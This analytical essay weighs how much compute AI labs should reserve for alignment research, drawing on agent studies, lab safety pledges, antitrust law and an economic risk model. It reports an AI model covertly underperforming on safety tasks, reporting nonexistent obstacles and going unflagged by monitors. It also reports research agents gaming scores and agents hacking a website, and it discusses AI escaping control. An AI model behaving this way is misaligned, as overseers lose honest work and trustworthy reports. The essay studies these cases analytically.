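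Nobody appears to have published a survey or scaling study that measures how alignment progress responds to compute, so economic models have to assume an answer. In Gan's baseline, if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51 percent. This reduction depends on Gan's assumption that safety compute builds knowledge that makes later AI less dangerous. The evidence for that assumption is indirect and comes mostly from individual experiments and from tests of how well AI agents do research.

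### Failures that appear only in large models

Some alignment problems don't exist in small models, so studying them takes a lot of compute. OpenAI recently found one in GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers noticed that on safety tasks the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capability research. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16 percent on those described as capability research, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

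The older GPT-5.6 Sol didn't do this. A team with access only to Sol, or to small open models, couldn't have found the problem or tested a fix for it.

Measuring a problem like this also takes a lot of compute. If every grading criterion were an independent trial, researchers would need roughly 500 trials under each description to tell a 10 percent rate from a 16 percent rate with reasonable confidence. Criteria from the same task aren't independent, so the real number is higher. Each trial is part of a coding session with a frontier model, and researchers would have to repeat the measurement for every fix they tried.

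### OpenAI's automated alignment researcher

AI agents that run their own experiments could use far more compute than people can, and the Superalignment plan relied on this. OpenAI wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. According to SCMP's *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, OpenAI would first train AI systems with human feedback, then train systems to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train systems to do alignment research. The company also planned to search automatically for problematic behavior and to stress-test the whole process.

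If such a researcher existed, a lab could add another by running a second copy, so the size of its research staff would depend mostly on its supply of chips. Until then, the plan needed people, and in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team was hiring heavily and particularly interested in machine learning researchers and engineers who hadn't worked much on alignment before.

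The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy said OpenAI's plan was fundamentally flawed because the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone could compel it to solve safety problems, according to SCMP. The newsletter writer thezvi objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an artificial general intelligence. If they are right, OpenAI would have had to solve much of the alignment problem before it could trust such a system to do alignment research.

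This objection is weaker against the agents labs now have, which do a narrow part of the research under supervision. But Astra's underperformance is a mild version of what Leahy feared. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behavior as misalignment. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, saw no evidence of a strategy. He thought it more likely that the model treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids openly refusing them.

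Whatever the cause, Astra completed about three-fifths as much of the work when the task looked like safety research. If that held for research in general, a lab that gave its safety and capability teams equal numbers of Astra agents would get much less safety research than capability research.

### The August 2026 study

The best evidence that compute can produce alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

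For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents could read one another's results and reuse the code.

The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

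fraction closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 percent would close half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, this mean is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one kind of sycophancy and ignoring the others. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

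For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, the methods also reduced bad behavior in automated audits, which tested the model in adversarial conversations of up to five turns.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

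The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents also had many more attempts, about 150 per failure compared with just over four human ideas. If the quality of a method follows a bell curve and every attempt is an independent draw, the best of 4 attempts will on average be about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 150 about 2.6, and the best of 1,500 about 3.4. The agents could therefore win without having better ideas on average. The calculation also suggests diminishing returns, since going from 150 to 1,500 attempts adds only 0.8 standard deviations, though agents that learn from earlier results might do better.

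Human guidance didn't help the agents either. The researchers launched 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. A shortage of human ideas therefore doesn't seem to be holding back research on failures that a benchmark can measure.

In a test closer to what a lab would need, Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. That set had only about 2,400 examples, while the developers of one open model used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for preference training.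 The score covers only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix, not overall alignment.

### How little compute the study used

The study shows that compute can produce alignment results, but it only weakly supports reserving a large share of a lab's compute for alignment. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training them all, at half an hour each, takes about 800 GPU-hours, which 1 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet could supply in about three minutes. This excludes the scoring, the agents' own inference and the experiments on larger models, but even if the total were a hundred times as large, that 1 percent could supply it in about five hours.

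The agents' inference probably cost more than the training. Chen and colleagues put inference at about $4 an hour for each agent, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 methods takes 75 GPU-hours, which would cost $150 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

Harder problems would need much more compute. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that testing one method took 1,000 GPUs for three days. Testing 150 methods would then take 10.8 million GPU-hours, or 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet for 26 days. Working on ten such failures at once would take 10 percent of the fleet for the same 26 days. The same kind of research could then go from needing almost no compute to needing a substantial share.

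Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, and finding short tests that predict the results of long ones. If either succeeds, researchers will need less compute for each useful result.

### Research that nobody can score

Running 150 experiments is useful only if researchers can tell which method worked best. If they had to pick a method at random, the result would be no better on average after 150 experiments than after four. The August study had benchmarks for comparing methods, but much of alignment research doesn't. No test can currently confirm whether a forecast about the dangers of future models is right, or whether a model believes what it says.

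Without a score, researchers have to rely on judgment, often called research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models have it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote safety research proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The test kept only ratings that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, and models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers had rated higher.

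The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other human researchers would agree with them 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 percent, about what they would get by guessing, even though both were among the strongest models at general agentic work.

Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, a model guessing at random would often score between 40 and 60 percent, so the test can't rank models reliably. But the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol give no sign that taste in safety research improves automatically as models get better at other things.

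The human advantage is also less certain than the 17-point gap suggests. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* pointed out that the human raters had discussed their judgments while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

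Before the discussions, human researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, so good judgment about safety proposals seems scarce among people too. Although alignment teams might therefore use additional compute on the wrong projects, a lab whose experts can't agree on which of two proposals is better may learn more by trying both, which takes more compute. The case for trying both is good when an experiment would settle the disagreement, but much weaker when the experts would also disagree about the results.

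*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tested research taste more broadly, in four research areas. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched human research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test measures how well a model predicts what researchers will do, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly. Still, together with TASTE, it suggests that agents are much better at improving a known score than at deciding what to study.

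Poor judgment can also do more damage than wasting compute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks because the people checking their work may miss mistakes. Even in the August study, where the scoring was clear, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None became a reported result, but the researchers caution that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

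### People and access to models

Staff time may limit alignment research more than chips do. Chen and colleagues write that progress on measurable failures still depends on a slow cycle in which people propose a method, run it and check whether the fix generalizes. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, nearly 40 times the cost of an hour of agent inference. Agents can run most of this cycle, so more compute can ease a staff shortage for this kind of work.

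People still have to decide what the agents should aim for. Before agents can work on a new failure, someone has to notice it and build a reliable benchmark, and Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need revising as models improve. When they let agents optimize for just one benchmark, the gains didn't generalize, so the choice of benchmarks matters. A lab that quadrupled its alignment compute without hiring anyone might soon run out of good benchmarks.

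The agents also tended to stay close to published methods. In the work on sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on an earlier paper. Forcing the agents to propose more novel methods gave much better audit results for power seeking but worse ones for sycophancy. So the agents may not need human help to improve on existing approaches, but there is little evidence yet that running more agents would produce a fundamentally new approach.

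OpenAI has argued that progress may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem itself, and that labs have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research. It gave these as reasons to fund independent conceptual and theoretical work. If the next important idea comes from mathematics done on paper, reserving a large share of a lab's chips for alignment research won't produce it much sooner.

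Some experiments also need access to unreleased models, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. A reserved share of compute would therefore help even a lab's own researchers much less if they were not allowed to use the newest models.

### What could use a large share now

Nobody has measured how much compute each kind of alignment research could use well, so the answers in this table are rough judgments.

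| Work | What limits it most | Could it use a large share now? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing measured failures in small models | Good benchmarks | No, the experiments are too cheap |
| Fixing failures in frontier models during long tasks | Chips and model access | Yes |
| Training deliberately flawed models and searching for rare failures | Chips, model access and staff | Yes, at frontier scale |
| Studying the internal activity of large models | Chips and people to interpret the results | Partly |
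| Forecasting risks and choosing research directions | Judgment | No |
| Mathematical theory | People and ideas | No |
| Agents working on questions that nobody can score | Ways to check the answers | Yes, but perhaps with little to show for it |

The case for more compute is strongest for experiments on frontier models, especially where the results are easy to check. A lab that now gives around 5 percent of its compute to safety work could probably use considerably more on these experiments. Going straight to 25 percent would be harder, because people would first have to design enough experiments and build the tests to judge them. Better AI agents could do some of that preparation, so the amount of compute that alignment research can use well may grow quickly.

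Agents working on open-ended questions could use almost any amount of compute. A company could meet a 25 percent minimum within days by running thousands of them on alignment problems, and end up with more proposals and papers than its researchers could evaluate.

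## Why fix the share in advance

Alignment research may be able to use much more compute next year than it can now, so a company might reasonably prefer to decide its budget case by case. The argument for committing to a number anyway has three premises:

1. Competition and the need for revenue squeeze safety budgets before other budgets.
2. A number set in advance is harder to erode quietly than a budget that leaders review every quarter.
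3. Rival labs will match a cost that they can see others bear.

If the first two claims are true, leaders who want to protect alignment research should commit to a share of compute while they still want to. The third matters because a lab that reserves compute alone may fall behind its competitors and drop its commitment.

### Pressure on safety budgets

People at the labs accept much of the first premise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks worse. Anthropic's share prospectus told investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, also argued that competition could make safety harder to prioritise, as Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and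 why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees. According to The Free Press Journal's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*, he argues that people will resist AI agents that don't act as they intend, so labs that neglect alignment will fall behind. Companies also face lawsuits if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to improve safety and security, and had not asked other labs to do the same.

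The market incentive to fund alignment research is strongest for failures that customers notice. A coding agent that deletes people's files will lose sales, but few customers will pay for research on whether a model three generations away might deceive its developers. A reserved share matters most for research that the market doesn't already protect.

The evidence that companies cut safety budgets before others is weaker. OpenAI's leaders also refused compute to long-range capability researchers, and Anthropic leaves some customer demand unmet. Pressure can also shift compute towards safety, as it did at OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its six-week training delay, the Associated Press reports, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The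 evidence better supports the narrower premise that compute is insecure for research without early benefits, which includes much alignment research.

### How a budget erodes

Suppose an alignment team has 10 percent of a lab's compute, and leaders trim its share by a twentieth every quarter. After three years it has

10 × 0.95¹² ≈ 5.4 percent.

Each of the twelve cuts may have had a good reason, and none of them looked like a decision to halve the budget. If the company had publicly promised 10 percent, the first cut would have broken the promise.

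The best evidence that public goals resist this kind of erosion comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required models above a certain capability to resist attempts to bypass their safeguards against requests about chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to build classifiers to block such requests, engineers had to run them cheaply in the company's products, and someone had to decide which customers got exemptions. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without something like the policy. When staff later considered changing the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

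Karnofsky advised on the policy and led its 2026 rewrite, so he is judging it as an insider, and he isn't sure the goal deserved all the effort it got. But the mechanism is plausible, because anyone in the company can cite a public goal when objecting to a decision that endangers it. OpenAI's researchers had much weaker grounds to object under its 20 percent pledge, because the company's leaders could refuse requests for compute without missing any published figure.

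### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

A company can also abandon a commitment openly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next risk level. The company removed that promise on February 24, 2026.

The main reason it gave was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties that made this worse:

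- The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

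Karnofsky adds that the promise distorted the incentives around risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Purnell, in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, linked the change to the pressure to make money and beat competitors while Anthropic and OpenAI were both pushing for stock-market listings. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a matter of trust, and points out that Karnofsky, who now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake, wasn't at Anthropic when the company made them. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, including when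 competitors didn't adopt similar commitments, though he accepts that Anthropic let people believe it was binding. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

Anthropic dropped the promise after about two and a half years, before ever having to pause. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a voluntary compute share will hold for a decade. But Anthropic announced the change, gave reasons and exposed itself to criticism, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its expected compute through a series of private refusals.

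A compute share may also be easier to keep than a promise to pause. Anthropic's promise to pause required little of the company until a model crossed a threshold, and then keeping it could have meant losing its place at the frontier. A share takes compute away from other work every day. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, cutting capability research from 60 to 55 percent of the total sets back its capability compute by about three weeks. Leaders can see whether they can accept that delay before they promise more.

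Karnofsky concluded that public goals work best when they are "ambitious but achievable", just as a runner does better aiming for a personal record than for a world record. For a lab that uses about 6 percent of its R&D compute for safety, a promise of 10 percent probably fits that description better than a promise of 25 percent.

### Whether rivals follow

Amodei gives unusual evidence that labs copy one another's safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but worries that candidates may cite the practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would give other companies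 a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy. When Amodei committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, Sam Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

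But publishing a framework or giving evaluators access takes little compute away from a lab's other work. No other large lab appears to have answered OpenAI's 2023 pledge with a percentage of its own. This leaves little evidence for the premise, though it isn't a fair test, because nobody outside OpenAI could see whether it was setting the compute aside. The regular disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would allow a better test. In the meantime, a lab can make its promise depend on what the others do.

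### A conditional pledge between two labs

In a conditional pledge, each lab commits to a percentage only if the others do too. As an example with invented numbers, suppose labs A and B are each deciding whether to reserve an extra tenth of their compute for alignment research. Each lab that does so lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, which is worth 2 points to each of them, but loses 3 points from slower products. If only one lab reserves the compute, it also loses 2 points of business to the other.

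| | B reserves | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A reserves** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
| **A doesn't** | A gets 4, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by not reserving whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 1 if B reserves and 0 instead of −3 if B doesn't. The same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 0, although each would get 1 if both reserved.

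Now suppose each lab can sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 0 either way. Signing can't leave A worse off, as long as both labs keep their word.

B might sign and then secretly use the chips for capability research. If A thinks B will deliver with probability *q*, its expected gain from signing and delivering is

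*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 3 = 4*q* − 3,

so A should sign only if it is at least 75 percent confident in B. Reliable reports would lower that bar a lot. Suppose the points cover a year, and accurate reports every two weeks let A stop as soon as B cheats. A then risks losing only 3 ÷ 26, or about 0.12 points, and should sign even if it is just over 10 percent confident. B also has less reason to cheat, because two weeks of cheating would gain it about 0.15 points and cost it most of the 1 point it would get from a year of cooperation.

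The example assumes both labs care about the shared risk. If B puts no value on reducing it, B gets −3 when both reserve compute, so B won't sign. Karnofsky thinks the real situation is closer to this than to a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat any unilateral slowdown as an opportunity. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival joined, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

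A pledge could avoid giving every lab a veto by taking effect once labs with, say, 80 percent of frontier compute had signed. Another option is to promise a modest share unconditionally and a larger one if others join. Anthropic's current policy similarly lists plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, then adds commitments that depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their level of protection and delay its own development if necessary. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell whether such a condition is met. Labs could check a compute share more easily, because comparing two percentages defined the same way takes less judgment than comparing two safety arguments.

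### Rigidity, waste and ceilings

Even if every lab keeps its promise, the promise could be the wrong one, because needs change and a specific target can pull effort away from better uses. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, led it to underinvest in many small improvements to general security. But a compute share is much less specific than a list of safeguards, since it sets only the budget and lets researchers change projects every week. The budget also grows automatically with the company. In Gan's model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work loses little unless that research also advances capabilities.

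The main alternative is to wait for a sign of danger. Fist and colleagues propose that AI companies move resources towards safer work only after automated research crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic's experience with biology tests shows that a company can spend months unsure whether it has crossed such a line. An unconditional minimum share doesn't depend on that judgment. A yearly review could still let leaders correct a bad number. Requiring six months' notice of any reduction would stop them from cutting the share in the week before a product launch.

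Compute is also an input, so a lab can use 10 percent of its chips for alignment and learn nothing. A team that has to use up its allowance may run pointless experiments. Karnofsky warns that people who think a safety requirement is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter but not its spirit.

A target for results would avoid spending compute on useless work, but nobody can yet measure most of the results that matter. The company would also have a reason to grade itself generously, much like the pressure Karnofsky felt over capability thresholds. With a fixed share, an auditor can count chip-hours without deciding whether a model is safe. To limit waste, the company could let the alignment team lend out compute it can't use yet and reclaim it later. The loan should be measured as a share of total compute, because if the fleet doubled between January and July, an hour lent in January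 would be half as large a share by July.

A fixed share gives teams a reason to relabel capability work as safety work. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, so rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture. That seems too pessimistic. A company can publish its definition of safety work along with the share and, if it changes the definition, report the share under both versions for a year. Outsiders would then see how much of an increase came from relabelling. A company with a poor safety culture could still cheat, but it would have to misreport specific jobs.

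Finally, a floor can become a ceiling, because once the alignment team has its promised 10 percent, leaders can refuse anything more by pointing to the promise. No lab has publicly run such a floor for long enough to show how often this would happen. The danger is greatest if the floor is at or below what the team already gets, since the promise then adds no compute but still gives leaders an excuse to refuse more. If the floor is well above current use, the team would be better off even if it never got more than that. A schedule that raises the floor over time, like ptd's, makes it harder to treat any one figure as enough.

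### Standards that block training or release

Some people would rather regulate safety outcomes than the share of compute. In November 2026 Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, the Associated Press reports. A company facing such a standard would have a strong reason to fund whatever research it needed to pass, and regulators wouldn't have to define alignment research or measure the compute used for it. A lab with an excellent method could also pass with little compute, while a fixed minimum share would require it to keep devoting compute to alignment research.

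Anthropic's old policy was a voluntary version of this idea, and its record is mixed. The company built the safeguards for the level it reached in May 2025, because engineers knew roughly what to build. For the higher levels, nobody knew how to meet the standard in time, so the company changed the policy instead. A government standard would be harder to escape, but it would have the same technical problem. If nobody can test whether a model is secretly misaligned, regulators must either block every advanced model or accept weak evidence.

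A compute floor and a safety standard can make up for each other's weaknesses. The floor provides compute for research before a dangerous model exists, including research on the tests that the standard needs. The standard prevents a company that has met the floor from releasing a model it has found to be unsafe. For example, a law could require labs to use 10 percent of their R&D compute for alignment research and to pass a safety review before training a significantly stronger model. If a lab failed the review, it could use the chips reserved for that training run to fix the problem. Meeting the floor shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe, because a lab can devote a lot of compute to a problem without solving it.

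### Whether antitrust law forbids a joint pledge

A company can set its own safety share without antitrust difficulty. An agreement between competitors is riskier under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal regardless of their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

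A joint promise to slow down could fall into the forbidden category. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, writes that a court would see it very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own development timetable. A shared floor for alignment research is closer to the joint investment agreement, especially if the floor is low enough for each lab to keep choosing its own pace. A shared cap on capability research looks much more like a limit on output, and a very high floor could too, since it would leave little compute for anything else.

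AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators also tried to add an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the companies' request "moat-digging" and suspects that big labs want to keep out competitors. The Los Angeles Times reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian lab Cohere, also opposes a waiver, and that Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need one before acting on safety.

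Officials have been more welcoming to narrower cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. But the article notes that the government's 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information covers technical threats, not companies' output, costs or strategic plans. Detailed compute allocations would reveal a lot about a lab's plans. An auditor who told the other labs only whether each had met its floor would reduce that problem.

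The labs also lack general guidance. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One expert doubted that agencies could weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all. The expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

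Separate conditional pledges might not avoid the antitrust problem, because a court could treat matching promises as an agreement. Before signing, the labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A request limited to a modest safety floor, with no cap on capability research and no exchange of training plans, would have a much better chance of a favorable response than a request for a joint slowdown. Congress could also require the same floor of every frontier lab, which would remove the need for an agreement and bind labs that refused to sign one.

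## Who gives up the compute

A minimum share sets how much compute alignment research gets but doesn't determine which other use has to shrink. A lab can take the compute from idle machines, customers or capability research.

Giving safety researchers a lab's idle machines would disrupt other work the least, but it would also provide the least compute. They could use these machines for work that can stop at a moment's notice, such as running thousands of short tests in search of a rare failure. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab, 7 percent of compute sits idle. If a third of that suited such work, safety's share of compute would rise by a little over 2 percentage points. Most of a larger increase would have to come from compute used for customers or capability research.

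The same transfer of compute can hurt service to paying customers much more than it would hurt training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its compute spending to serve paying customers and at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. Moving 5 percentage points of the total to safety work would take nearly a fifth of the paying customers' compute if it all came from them, but less than 8 percent of the compute for training, research and internal use if it all came from there.

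### How Gan's model works

Gan uses a mathematical model of one lab to compare the two sources during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator then changes these shares to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

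Capability research advances at the rate

pace = *φ* × (*x* × *K*)^*ε*,

where *x* is its share, *K* is the lab's total compute and *φ* is how productive research is with the current model. The power *ε* determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. In the baseline it is one half, so cutting the share from 50 to 40 percent multiplies the pace by √(40 ÷ 50), or about 0.89.

| Allocation (capability, safety, customers) | Pace of capability research | End of the takeoff period |
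|---|---|---|
| 50%, 5%, 45% | Full speed | Month 18 |
| 40%, 15%, 45% (research pays) | 11% slower | About month 19.3 |
| 50%, 15%, 35% (customers pay) | Full speed | Month 18 |

The delay is only about 1.3 months because compute keeps growing, so the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Gan divides the danger into two kinds. State risk builds up for every month the lab spends at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to escape control. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however fast or slowly the lab makes it. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

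risk per month = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−*S*).

Half of the lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work like studying the models the lab has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute reserved for safety, so tripling that share from 5 to 15 percent speeds up total safety learning by only about 37 percent.

Slowing capability research keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer, which adds state risk, but it also gives the lab more time to learn before reaching the next level. In the baseline, the extra learning outweighs the added state risk, so moving a percentage point of compute from research to safety cuts risk by about 25 percent more than moving it from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking the compute from customers would cut risk more.

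### From 75 to 51 percent

The regulator may take only a limited amount from customers. In Gan's main comparison, they can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% for safety | 75.0% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, paid by customers | 57.7% |
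| 25.8% for safety at first, then 5%, paid by customers | 52.1% |
| Safety share adjusted in twelve stages, paid by customers | 51.0% |

Policies that peak early do better because knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. The best twelve-stage policy starts by giving safety research more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent halfway through the climb in capability.

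This would hurt the business because capability research keeps its 50 percent throughout, so customers would start with less than 17 percent of the compute instead of 45 percent. A lab that suddenly took away most of the capacity its customers use might never win them back, and the model doesn't include that risk.

Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the twelve-stage policy lowers it to 14 percent. The two runs differ only in the assumed starting danger, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The model calculates the total risk over the whole period, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The policy cuts *H* by almost half in both runs, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

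### When capability research should pay

Customers lose something wherever the lab takes the compute from, because slower research means better models reach them later. Gan therefore compares how much taking compute from each source reduces risk for the same loss of customer services.

Whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips after the takeoff period, when capability research is no longer needed in the model. If customers can use all of those chips immediately, their share of compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent. Taking compute from research delays that jump, so customers lose less by giving up some of their own compute now. For the same loss of services, taking it from research would remove about a quarter less risk.

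If customers can't use the extra chips, perhaps because the lab built its hardware for training, they lose much less from a delay. Taking the reserved compute from other research then removes about a third more risk than taking it from customers. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period.

In the main comparison, the timing of safety compute matters more than its source. Even if customers can't use the extra chips, letting the regulator cut research as well improves the twelve-stage policy by only 0.9 percentage points, whereas moving safety compute earlier had gained almost 7. But if the regulator may take about 30 percent of customer services instead of 11.5, research becomes the better source of further compute whether or not customers can use the extra chips, because customers have so little left.

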